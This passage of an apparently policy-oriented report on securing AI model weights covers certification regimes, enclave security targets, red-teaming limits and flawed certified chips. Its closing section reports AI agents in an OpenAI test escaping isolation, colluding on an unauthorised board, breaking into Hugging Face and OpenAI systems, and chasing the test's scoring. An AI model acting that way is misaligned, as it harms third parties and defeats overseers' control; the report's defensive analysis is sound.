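Several groups hope that AI can reduce the effort. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project that Galois, a formal methods company, runs with Math, Inc. and funding from RAND. They will attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program in the Linux operating system that encrypts traffic between computers. These lines let two computers agree on keys, and the aim is to prove that the code follows its protocol and never uses memory incorrectly. At seL4's rate, the proof would take one person about a year and a half. WireGuard is already widely used, which makes it a more convincing test than a program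 written to be easy to verify.

A more ambitious project, Keystone, aims to build software with machine-checked guarantees for serving language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) lists the clean specification of inference among the project's attractions, though that specification also has to define how numbers are rounded.

ARIA, a British research agency, funds Keystone, and its call for proposals stated that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". An AI model can write the proof because a separate program checks every step. People still have to read the statement being proved, since a correct proof of a weak claim gives little security. Keystone and the WireGuard project are at an early stage, so a developer shouldn't yet plan around a verified inference engine.

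Gekker and colleagues suggest network equipment that provably can't upload more than a stated amount of data, a smaller target that would be more useful for a certificate. The simplest version needs a counter, a clock and a rule for when to stop. A proof would strengthen the outbound cap without requiring any claims about the model.

All such proofs depend on the hardware. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor behaves as documented. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read the operating system's memory. The seL4 developers had to add a workaround, even though the verified code was correct. A proof about a data limiter would similarly assume that its clock keeps time and that nobody has laid a second cable. Verifying the circuit design would remove some of these assumptions, but somebody would still have to check that the factory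 had built the circuit as designed. Inspectors and guards can check many of the remaining assumptions in an SIDC, but an SWM in hostile hands would have to rely on its enclosure.

### Ready now and years away

RAND acknowledges that the SIDC's restrictions make it unsuitable for most purposes, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An SIDC can't train models, so its weights have to come from a training site that may be less secure. Agents that browse the web or use outside services wouldn't work there unless somebody copied the material in first. Fixed software also delays security patches, although isolation should make many flaws harder to exploit.

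Emergency response is a surprising use to recommend if the service is as slow and intermittent as Comer and Young describe. Planners could use such a system to prepare for a flood, but a rescue team might need an answer within seconds. The availability requirement may have changed between March and August.

RAND says developers can build an SIDC today with proven technology, while Gekker and colleagues think the SWM is years away. Both can be right, because an SWM has to protect the weights even from an attacker who has physical possession of the device, whereas an SIDC only has to keep the attacker out of the building. An SIDC could presumably use existing accelerators and rely on walls, guards and a small staff to protect them from physical attack. Governments have used diodes, isolated networks and shielded rooms for decades. The SWM needs a new chip and an enclosure that can withstand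 state attackers, and neither exists yet.

RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the whole system remains untested even if each part is familiar. RAND classifies the SIDC as an SL5 facility, but the draft SL5 standard also calls for tamper protection inside the accelerators, which current chips lack. A site with today's chips might therefore meet RAND's definition of SL5 but not the draft's. An SIDC is consistent with Nevo's view that no existing plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, because an SIDC gives up full use.

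The two designs would work well together, since an intruder who got into the building would still have to defeat the module. Until such modules exist, certifiers of an SIDC have to count everyone who can touch the accelerators as part of the trusted computing base.

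## Documenting the boundary and keeping the document true as the system changes

Whatever hardware a developer chooses, someone has to write down where the boundary runs, what it should stop and the assumptions it depends on. A cryptographic module's security policy does this for one small device, and two other traditions do it for larger systems. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products, usually starts with a product that many customers might buy. US government practice, which follows NIST's guidelines, starts with one working system and is used to decide whether that system may go into service.

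### Common Criteria

Common Criteria (2022) calls whatever is under evaluation the target of evaluation. The target can be a chip, an application, part of a product, or a local network with all its terminals, servers, network equipment and software. A Weight Enclave, the isolated network in the draft SL5 standard, could therefore be a target. Common Criteria also warns developers not to present an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole product.

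A protection profile sets out what customers need from a type of product, whatever its design. A security target describes one actual product, and its developer may claim that the product meets a profile. Eurosmart's *Security IC Platform Protection Profile* (2025), a 113-page draft for the kind of chip found in bank cards, starts with threats, security policies and assumptions, then gives the objectives that address them. No profile for weight enclaves seems to exist. If one did, developers who claimed to meet it would have to address the same list of threats, and customers could compare their answers.

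atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), from the laboratory that tested QASM, describes the security target as the basis for agreement between developer and evaluator on exactly which security properties the evaluation covers. Everything outside the target is its operational environment, and the document lists assumptions about it, such as guards at the door. The rules don't allow assumptions about the target itself, because its behaviour is what the evaluator has to check. A developer therefore can't include its accelerators in the target and simply assume that they resist tampering. It could leave them outside and make the assumption there, but then the decrypted weights would be outside too.

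Security targets also typically assume that administrators always follow the rules, as Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) notes. That assumption may be fine for an office firewall, but a bribed administrator is one of the main threats to weights. An enclave's security target would need a weaker assumption, for example that no two authorised people conspire.

An evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, shows a buyer how thoroughly the evaluator examined the product. The examination includes a search for vulnerabilities, graded from 1 to 5. Article 4 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets up the EU's certification scheme (EUCC), labels grades 1 and 2 "substantial" and grades 3 to 5 "high".

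Even a grade 5 rating is little evidence that a product would withstand OC5 attackers. Evaluators score an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires, and a product at grade 5 should withstand attacks that score up to 24 in the general scoring table. An attack that takes more than six months and needs several kinds of expert exceeds that limit, because it scores 19 for time and 8 for expertise, a total of 27. An OC5 operation has a thousand specialists and several years, which is enough for such an attack.

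Common Criteria also allows composition, which ISO (2022) presents as a way to evaluate complex products by reusing evaluations of their parts. For example, when a payment program runs on a certified chip, the program's evaluator reuses the chip's results and checks that the program follows the chip maker's instructions. An enclave could combine certified encryptors and key stores in the same way, but each part's assumptions have to hold inside the enclave. If the encryptor was certified on the assumption that administrators are honest, but the enclave has to be secure against hostile ones, somebody has to evaluate the encryptor again with that threat in mind.

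### The system security plan

In US government practice, the authorisation boundary encloses all the components that a senior official approves together and leaves out connected systems that have their own approval. A system security plan describes what is inside the boundary, who is responsible for it, what it connects to, and how the system implements each control from NIST's catalogue. The official reads the plan alongside an assessor's findings and a list of unsolved problems, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A system can therefore go into service with known weaknesses if a named person has accepted them.

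A control overlay such as the SL5 draft still leaves decisions for the plan to record. For instance, the control that restricts enclaves to authorised software requires a periodic review of the software list, but Thiergart and colleagues don't fix the period, so one developer could review the list weekly and another yearly. *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for choosing controls, borrows from the other tradition by letting users add controls according to their assumptions. Its options include "AI as Insider Threat" and "Distrust Construction Firms", and two more are still placeholders.

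| Subject | Security target | System security plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Links every threat to a measure or an assumption | Describes threats and controls, but need not link them one by one |
| Depth of testing | States a fixed set of evaluation tasks | Leaves this to a separate assessment |
| Staff | Usually assumes they are competent and honest | Names those responsible and covers vetting, training and incidents |
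| Unfinished work | Has no place for it | Includes planned controls, with known weaknesses in an accompanying list |
| Connected systems | Describes the target's interfaces | Also identifies the systems at the other end and who owns them |

An enclave needs both a security target and a plan. The security target can hold the technical claims, but much of an enclave's trusted computing base is people and daily routines, which fit better in the plan.

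### A one-page security target for a Weight Enclave

The example below describes an imaginary enclave in one room. "OPEN" marks entries that nobody could honestly complete today.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Enclave A, with the accelerators, servers, switches, storage, key store and outbound limiter on hardware list 14, and the programs on software list 212 |
| Use | Training and running models whose weights take up at least 1 TB |
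| Assets | Weights, checkpoints, optimiser states, adapters, and the keys that decrypt them; confidentiality only |
| Attackers | Outsiders who control the surrounding network; one hostile employee in any role; a model in the enclave, treated as a hostile program |
| Attacker class | OPEN: no accepted test shows resistance to OC4 or OC5 |
| Assumptions | The building meets a named subset of ICD 705; staff enter only in pairs, and no pair conspires; every other site with the same weights has an equivalent certificate |
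| Exclusions | The model's behaviour; imitation from its replies; know-how; backdoors planted before signing or during chip manufacture; loss of service; leaks small enough to fit within the outbound limit, including any single key |

The next table lists the crossings, including those that have nothing to do with the main network.

| Crossing | Rule |
|---|---|
| Programs in | Two people review and sign each one |
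| Training data in | Through the staging area. OPEN: how much poisoned data the screening misses |
| Requests in | Text in a fixed format |
| Replies, logs and status out | Through one shared limiter, at no more than 10 kB in any second |
| Encrypted drives in and out | Two approvals, with the key sent separately |
| Management connections | Consoles in the room, with no line out |
| Time signal in | One-way link |
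| New parts in | Acceptance tests and a check of each chip's identity |
| Failed parts out | Nothing that can store data, which staff destroy on site |
| Power, cooling and radio emissions | Filtered supply and shielded racks. OPEN: how much shielding is enough |
| People | No electronic devices in or out |

Each claim needs to be documented alongside a result that would prove it wrong. The FIPS 140-3 test standard has a similar layout. After each requirement, it lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024).

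| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. At most 10 kB leaves by network in any second | More arrives outside while a test machine floods the limiter or somebody restarts it |
| 2. Only programs on the signed list run | An altered or withdrawn program runs |
| 3. No one person can approve a program, raise the limit or release a drive | A single account succeeds |
| 4. Destroying the key makes every stored copy unreadable | A checkpoint loads afterwards |
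| 5. No sequence of approved operations puts weights into a reply | OPEN: no known product prevents composition attacks |
| 6. Nobody can read accelerator memory from the host or with attached equipment | OPEN: current chips don't protect against physical attack |

Common Criteria lists computer processes among possible threat agents, so treating the model as an attacker needs no change to the standard.

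The developer could delete claims 5 and 6, which would make the document shorter and true. The four remaining claims are still useful. The limiter in claim 1 slows theft over the network, but someone could carry the whole model past it at once on a single drive, so claim 3 matters just as much. Claim 4 is probably the hardest to test, because the tester has to know where all the copies are.

### What the present rules do about change

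A Common Criteria certificate applies only to the version it names. CCUF's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that a certificate for v1.0 of a product does not cover v1.0.1. Even small updates create paperwork. When the program CertAgent/Dhuma moved from patch level 0.3 to 0.4, its developer revised the security target and user guidance in January 2025 and finished an impact analysis in March, according to the Common Criteria portal.

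A training cluster's code, firmware and weights may all change on the same day. The weights are the easiest to handle. QASM's customers load new keys all the time without affecting its certificate, because the certificate covers the types of key and how the device handles them. New weights can likewise count as data, provided the model isn't smaller than the security target allows. The size matters because a 100 GB model would take a tenth as long to move out of Enclave A as a 1 TB model.

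Code and firmware are harder. The May 2025 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* sorts submissions into twelve types, of which these matter most here:

| Change to the module | Work for the laboratory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New contact details or corrected grammar | No testing | Same certificate and expiry date |
| Code that doesn't affect security | Confirm this and test the new version | Same certificate and expiry date |
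| Fix for a published vulnerability | Confirm that nothing unrelated changed, and test what did | Same certificate and expiry date, normally without the old version |
| Security changes below 30 per cent | Repeat a full set of standard tests under the latest rules | New certificate and expiry date |
| Anything larger | Complete validation | New certificate and expiry date |

New certificates last five years, except interim ones, which last two. Interim certificates are a temporary measure in which the government checks less of the laboratory's work.

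For the 30 per cent rule, the laboratory counts changes separately for algorithms, secrets, services, self-tests and states. Changing two of ten services counts as 20 per cent. The measure is crude because a single mistake in the code that checks firmware signatures could undo the device's security. But the percentage only determines the type of submission, and the laboratory still has to test whatever the change affects. The rule can't be applied to a research group's training code, which, unlike a module, has no finite list of items from which to calculate a percentage.

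*Assurance Continuity* (2025), from Sweden's Common Criteria certification body, CSEC, gives two ways to extend a certificate to a new version. Minor changes go through maintenance, which relies on an impact analysis, while major changes need a re-evaluation, in which the evaluator can reuse earlier work. In an amendment to the EUCC rules, the European Commission (2025) defines a major change as any change to the target or its environment that may adversely affect the assurance in the certificate. For an enclave, that could include hiring a new guard company or cutting a hole in the wall for a cable.

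EUCC also provides for re-assessment, which checks whether an unchanged product still meets its requirements as attackers improve. The server processors that the interposer attacks defeated in 2025 had not changed since the year before, but a claim that they resisted attacks made with cheap equipment had become false.

All these procedures are slow. An Intel module spent at least 341 days in the FIPS queue, 250 of them waiting for its review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. An enclave that approved ten new programs a day would approve 3,410 in that time. Ordinary software has the same problem on a smaller scale. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reports that version 1.0.0 of the Go programming language's cryptographic module was still in review after version 1.26.0 had received its algorithm certificate.

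NIST wants to automate part of the process. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which laboratories submit test evidence in a structured form that software can process. This should shorten the queue for modules, but someone would still have to write a specification for code that researchers rewrite every day.

### A small core, a certified process or constant checking

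One answer is to certify only a small, rarely changed part of the system. Oracle's *FIPS 140-3 Kernel Module Implementation* (2026) describes a precedent in the kernel, the central part of the Linux operating system. The kernel's cryptographic code used to be mixed in with the rest, so the certified boundary changed every time Oracle compiled a new kernel. Oracle has now moved that code into a separate file, fips140.ko, which checks its own integrity when it loads. Programmers can change the rest of the kernel without altering the file.

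In an enclave, the core could consist of the outbound limiter, the key store and the mechanism that checks code signatures. Researchers could then change their training programs daily without touching the certified parts. This approach works for claims the core can enforce alone, such as the limit of 10 kB a second. It doesn't help with claim 5, because each new program adds possible combinations of operations.

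The precedent is also a better model for documentation than for security. Linux runs all kernel code with the same privileges, so a flaw elsewhere in the kernel could let an attacker read the memory that fips140.ko uses, even if the file is unchanged. An enclave's core needs stronger separation. A limiter has that separation if it runs in its own box on the only outgoing cable, but not if it runs as a program on one of the servers.

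A second answer is to certify the way the developer makes changes. An EUCC certificate can include an assessed patching process, which the holder can then use to apply patches. FedRAMP, which covers cloud services for the US government, has a similar arrangement. Its *Significant changes* treats regular maintenance as routine if a mature process handles it, often automatically, but replacing every physical firewall to fix a flaw doesn't count as routine.

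This suits a training cluster's pace, but it provides weaker evidence. An auditor might slip 50 deliberately flawed programs into the approval queue. If reviewers caught all of them, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than about 6 per cent of similar flaws, but a capable attacker would write a less obvious flaw. A good process also can't reveal changes made outside it.

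Continuous re-attestation addresses that last problem. A server could use the remote attestation that the SL5 draft requires of accelerators to compare every machine with the approved list each hour. For 20,000 accelerators, it would check about six signatures a second, which one server could easily handle. The certificate would name the list and the rule for adding entries to it, and would lapse for any machine that didn't match.

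The hourly checks share the weaknesses of attestation. Attestation shows what a machine loaded when it started, so a machine last restarted in March will still report March's measurements in October, even if an intruder has since taken over the running program. Restarting machines regularly would help but would interrupt training. A stolen attestation key would make the hourly checks worthless, and signatures cannot show that a technician has plugged in another cable.

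The three methods fit together because each covers different changes. In Enclave A, they could divide the work as follows:

| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Record its fingerprint and size; no new approval |
| New training program | Approve and sign under the certified process, then confirm by attestation |
| New switch firmware | The same, and repeat the tests of any crossing it could affect |
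| Replacement accelerator | Check its identity and run the acceptance tests |
| New limiter firmware | Have the laboratory test it before use |
| New cable out of the room | Revise the security target and have the evaluator look again |

The whole scheme depends on the approved list, which is also its weakest point. Anyone who can add a program to the list can make a malicious machine pass every hourly check, so the list belongs in the certified core.

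Urgent fixes need their own rule. If the limiter turns out to have a serious flaw, the operator can keep the certified version or install a fix that no laboratory has tested. A sensible security target would include a safe state for this situation, such as stopping all outgoing traffic. This would reduce availability, but Enclave A has no availability guarantee.

### How much to publish

Both certification traditions separate a public claim from confidential evidence. In FIPS validation, the public part is the security policy, and EUCC lets developers publish a security target with sensitive details removed. The European Commission defines a separate evaluation technical report, in which the evaluator gives its findings and the reasons for them.

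AI developers publish less information that a tester could use. System cards, the reports that accompany new models, mostly cover what a model can do and how it behaves. When these cards or the newer risk reports discuss weight security, they tend to name kinds of measures, such as access controls and monitoring. Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections also mentions limits on outgoing data and states which attackers the measures don't address. But it gives no figure that a tester could check, whereas QASM's security policy names the exact firmware and every service.

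Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. A spy can use suppliers' names to decide whom to bribe, and a burglar can use a floor plan to plan a break-in. But cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Outsiders can also find mistakes that the designers missed, as the researchers who broke the trusted execution environments did.

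A reasonable test for publishing a detail about a protection is whether the protection still works when the attacker knows that detail. The developer can publish the 10 kB/s limit, because a thief who knows the figure still has to wait. Alarm thresholds fail the test, because a thief who knows what volume triggers the alarm will stay just below it. By this test, Enclave A's claims, assumptions, exclusions and types of crossing could be public, while guard schedules and the list of unfixed faults would go only to the evaluator.

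Exclusions are the hardest case. A capable state learns nothing new from "This certificate does not cover physical attacks on accelerators," but it does learn something from "the racks in the north room have no shielding." Leaving out the second statement is defensible only if the public version contains no claim that all racks are shielded.

The developer could also publish a fingerprint of the complete confidential document on the day the certificate takes effect. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the contents. But if somebody later stole the weights and the parties disagreed about what the developer had promised, they could use the fingerprint to check whether the document they were relying on was the original.

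## What independent tests can and cannot show

The security target for the imaginary Enclave A paired each claim with a result that would prove it wrong. An independent tester's job is to look for those results. Testers can find some of them quickly if they exist, such as an unsigned program that runs. Every test a developer can afford could still miss others, such as a way in known only to a foreign intelligence service.

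### From checking lists to breaking in

The table lists claims roughly from narrow to broad. The pass criteria are examples for Enclave A, except for the shielding figure, which comes from the draft SL5 standard.

| Test and procedure | Claim it can refute | Example of a pass | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance check: compare every machine, cable, program and product certificate with the lists | The enclave matches its documents | Nothing unlisted, and every encryptor has a current certificate | Whether the documented design is secure |
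| Acceptance test: pick accelerators at random, try to read protected memory and load unsigned firmware | Delivered chips have the promised protections | Every attempt on every sampled chip fails | Chips outside the sample, and backdoors that need a secret command |
| Outbound measurement: flood the limiter and record what arrives outside | At most 10 kB leaves in any second | No one-second window holds more, even during a restart | Exits that don't pass through the limiter |
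| Exfiltration test: plant a dummy weights file and try to move it out unnoticed | The security team would notice a theft | An alarm within the agreed time | Slower or better disguised thefts |
| Emanations test: put a transmitter in a closed rack and measure outside | The racks block radio signals | At least 100 decibels of reduction at every frequency tested | Leaks through power cables, and seals that wear out later |
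| Code review: specialists read the limiter's source code and compile it | The limiter has no serious flaws | No serious finding remains, and the compiled file matches the one in use | Flaws the reviewers missed |
| Penetration test: specialists attack named systems for a few weeks | Nobody with a given level of access can reach the weights | They find no route | Routes that take more time or skill |
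| Red team: a team pursues one goal, such as the dummy file, by any permitted means | The organisation as a whole can stop a determined thief | The team fails, or the defenders catch it in time | Attackers with more people, money or freedom |

Conformance checks find ordinary mistakes, such as a forgotten cable, and they are quick where a product certificate exists. Thiergart and colleagues require encryptors between sites to have at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation, so an assessor can compare each device's model and firmware version with NIST's public list. The risk is that assessors check only the paperwork. Gekker and colleagues want audits to test what an organisation has actually implemented. In an enclave, that means trying to reach the internet from a machine inside it, as well as reading the documentation of its network restrictions.

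Testing a random sample of accelerators can reveal common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. If a developer receives 20,000 chips, tests 300 at random and finds no fault, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are faulty, which still allows for nearly 200 bad chips. If a spy has altered only ten, the sample has about a 14 per cent chance of including one of them. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the developer would have to test about 5,200 chips. Thiergart and colleagues also call for physical inspection and checks for counterfeits, which should help against parts swapped in transit, but a chip altered in the factory may look like all the others.

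Measurements of outgoing data depend on when the tester starts timing. Suppose the limiter resets its counter at the start of every second. It could release 10 kB just before a reset and another 10 kB just after, so 20 kB would leave within a fraction of a second. A tester who measured only from one reset to the next would pass this limiter, even though it would fail a check of every possible one-second window.

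An exfiltration test mainly tests whether the security team notices a theft. Enclave A's cap allows 8.64 GB to leave over ten days, so testers who smuggle out 5 GB of a dummy model haven't refuted the claim about the cap. If no alarm sounds, though, they have refuted the claim that the security team would notice. If the team catches ten attempts out of ten, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would catch at least 74 per cent of similar attempts, but a real thief may try something quite different.

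Shielding is easy to measure. With 100 decibels of shielding, a one-watt transmitter inside the rack produces a tenth of a nanowatt outside, which a good receiver can pick up. The tester moves the antenna along the door, the seams and the cable openings, where leaks are most likely. But this test doesn't show whether the computers inside emit anything that reveals the weights. To test that, the tester could load one of two dummy models at random, record the signals outside, ask analysts which model was running, and repeat this 100 times. Analysts who are only guessing will be right about 50 times, and will reach 60 or more in only about 3 per cent of such experiments. A score near 50 is some evidence that the signals don't reveal which model is running, but only to those analysts, using that equipment and recordings of that length.

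Code review can include a rough estimate of how many flaws the reviewers missed. Suppose two people review the limiter separately. One finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The two have found 25 between them, so about five remain. This estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same kinds of flaw, which Gekker and colleagues say is likely for AI models trained on similar data.

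A penetration tester tries to find as many weaknesses as possible in a fixed list of systems, whereas a red team needs only one route to its goal, which may include physical entry through the reception desk, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Anderson's panel pointed out in 1972 that a failed attack proves little, and this applies to both methods. Their most useful product is the list of weaknesses. Gekker and colleagues suggest deadlines for fixing these, for example two weeks for urgent ones and four for other serious ones, followed by a retest. They also want rules for weaknesses that a team found but had no time to exploit, since a report that mentions only successful attacks would leave those out.

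In a variant called purple-teaming, attackers and defenders work together and fix problems as they go. This is probably the best way to improve an enclave, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence because the defenders know the attack is coming.

### Imitating an attacker nobody can hire

A developer can hire a red team to imitate a crime syndicate (OC3) or some of the standard operations of leading states (OC4), though often at a high price. But according to Gekker and colleagues, "no commercial service can fully simulate" an attacker at OC5, the top of RAND's scale. The difference in labor alone makes this plausible. A red team of 20 people working for three months puts in five person-years, while the thousand specialists of an OC5 operation put in 2,000 person-years over two years, or 400 times as much.

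Gekker and colleagues propose instead giving the red team access and information it could not obtain by itself. The developer would provide an insider's login details, let the team into the building, and explain how the system works. It would also simulate zero-days (vulnerabilities the defenders don't know about and so can't have fixed) by giving the team the network access such a flaw would provide. The planners would base this help on realistic intelligence about what leading states can do.

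This kind of exercise tests the remaining defences and skips the ones the team was let through. If the team starts with control of a server in the outer network and gets the dummy weights, the result is conclusive, since a stronger attacker could do the same. If the team fails, the developer has some evidence that losing one server would not be a disaster, but still doesn't know how easily an attacker could take over that server.

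The planners also have to choose which components to give the team access to. In a system with 30 important components, they could run 30 exercises and hand over a different one each time. But there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, and a leading state could know of undisclosed flaws in several components at once. It might also know of a flaw in a component the planners didn't think to include. Extra access doesn't make the team more skilled, so it still can't try techniques that only OC5 attackers know.

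A red team's result is therefore meaningful only alongside the conditions of the test. A report that the red team failed could describe a test by three people who had a week and a list of forbidden tactics. Gekker and colleagues note that organisations frequently give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, or have no way to enforce repairs afterwards. They propose a specification that states the person-years, the budget and the permitted tactics, including malicious software, deception of staff and physical entry. They add that too rigid a specification might put developers off.

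Government red teams could imitate real attacks more closely because they can draw on secret intelligence about attackers' methods. But any team of outsiders with full design documents and working credentials would be an excellent target for spies, so the specification also has to cover how the developer shares them safely.

Some of the people recommending these tests also sell them. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which offers red-teaming and security audits to AI developers, and two of them are co-founders who own shares in it. The agenda discloses this and acknowledges that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Invited experts, rather than the authors, gave the scores that ranked specifications for top-tier red teams second for cost-effectiveness, but Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND had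 independent reviewers look specifically for bias. The statement about OC5 is credible partly because it admits a limit to what firms like Irregular can offer, although it also supports the case for a new and expensive service.

### Two flaws that certified chips carried for years

Security chips are much simpler than an enclave, and laboratories have decades of experience testing them. Even so, two serious flaws in software from Infineon, a German chip maker, went unnoticed through many evaluations.

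Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner institutions found the first, known as ROCA, in January 2017. Infineon's software library was supposed to build each RSA key pair from two random prime numbers, but the primes followed a pattern. An attacker could use the pattern to calculate the private key from the public one without touching the device. *Public disclosure*, from Masaryk's security research centre, CRoCS, estimated that breaking one 2,048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in computing time. Devices with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ certificates had contained the flaw since at least 2012.

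Infineon sold the chips to many other manufacturers. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) lists disk encryption on some Windows computers, YubiKey 4 security keys and electronic identity cards among the affected products. SecurityWeek reports that Estonia suspended about 760,000 identity cards, which its citizens also use to vote. In some PCs, the faulty library was in Infineon's trusted platform module, a chip that checks whether the computer's hardware and software are genuine. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* states that the module had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4.

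A functional test like the one for QASM's key generation could not have caught ROCA, because the faulty keys worked. They were too predictable, which can be detected only by examining the library's code or a large collection of keys. The researchers analyzed the statistics of keys exported from smartcards and did not need to take a chip apart or read its code. A laboratory could have done the same analysis if someone had thought of it.

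The second flaw, EUCLEAK, became public in September 2024. The duration of one step in making a digital signature varied slightly with a secret number, and the difference showed in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. An attacker needs physical access and expensive equipment to extract the key. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists YubiKey 5 devices with firmware before 5.7.0 and the YubiHSM 2 before 2.4.0 as affected. The YubiHSM 2 is a small hardware security module that an enclave might use to store keys.

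NinjaLab, the French laboratory that discovered EUCLEAK, reported that the vulnerability had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. This is more troubling than ROCA in one respect, because evaluators at those levels look specifically for leaks through timing and emissions. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had to recertify some products, which now meet the criteria only with updated software.

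### Evidence that certification helps

Two famous failures are a poor basis for judging certification in general. The best available data come from *sec-certs* (2023), which checked 5,356 Common Criteria certificates against the US National Vulnerability Database and found at least one known flaw for 362 of them, about 7 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because many flaws never enter the database.

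Products that had gone through more demanding evaluations tended to have less severe flaws. The correlation between assurance level and average severity was −0.28, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The correlation between average severity and the depth of the evaluator's search for vulnerabilities was −0.34. The number of flaws hardly changed with the level of evaluation. This pattern is consistent with evaluators catching the worst mistakes and missing many of the smaller ones.

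The study modestly supports certification, but it compares certified products only with one another, so it doesn't show how uncertified ones would have done. Products certified at high levels may also have milder flaws because they are simpler. The analysis leaves out smartcards because their makers rarely report flaws to the US database, so it can't offset the evidence from ROCA. Of the flaws it covers, 59 per cent became public after the product was certified. The most common types, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, were similar to those in ordinary open-source software.

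Certification also helps after a flaw is discovered. The published documents name the parts inside a product, so outsiders can trace which products contain a faulty part. For the ROCA flaw, the software tool *sec-certs* linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. Researchers who attacked the chip in Google's Titan security key spent half a day to a day searching for similar products by hand. The same search took 15 minutes with *sec-certs*.

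In June 2017 an Austrian company sent all EU members a warning that named two products affected by a faulty library. Estonia's ID card used the same library on a different certified chip, so the warning didn't alert the government, which learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before elections. If AI developers published the makes and versions of their encryptors and key stores, outsiders could trace a faulty part to the enclaves that used it, which is a reason not to keep suppliers' names secret.

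Some certificates in the study were accurate but of little use. One network camera passed on the assumption that attackers could not connect anything to its local network, so the laboratory had probably not tested the connection that would worry a buyer most. Another vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when its product was certified. Several vendors said that a known flaw lay outside the evaluated part of their product and gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

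No comparable data exist for AI developers. Gekker and colleagues propose studies of whether different assessors reach the same verdict on the same organisation, and whether organisations that score well then have fewer security incidents. Until somebody does these studies, a good score in an AI security audit will be hard to interpret.

### Boundaries that were open in practice

The camera's certificate depended on the assumption that one connection was closed. Several AI developers made similar assumptions in 2026 and were wrong. Those incidents involved environments for testing and training models, which a certificate for stored weights might not have covered, but they are the best recent evidence of how a boundary in use can differ from the documented one.

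On 11 July, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later stated that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

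According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It ended the attack two days after detecting it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered part of the intrusion on its own side and began revoking credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in the investigation, and Hugging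 Face replied that it already had. OpenAI realised only then, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were the attackers.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, so the company could have recognised the risk sooner. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. In the terms of a security target, it had treated the models only as the thing under test, when it should also have treated them as attackers.

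A conformance check would probably have passed the environment, because it had no direct connection to the internet. But "no direct access to the internet" is a weaker claim than "no route to the internet", and OpenAI needed the stronger one. An assessor can check the weaker claim by looking at the network settings, but refuting the stronger one requires finding a route. In July, the models found one before any tester did.

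The investigation by Wijk and colleagues illustrates what outsiders can learn after an incident. Two of the investigators work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and published 91 pages. They state that, apart from the exceptions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents and most of the period in which the behaviour developed.

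METR has since called for investigations that also look for root causes, such as training runs that rewarded the behaviour. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and require deep access, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

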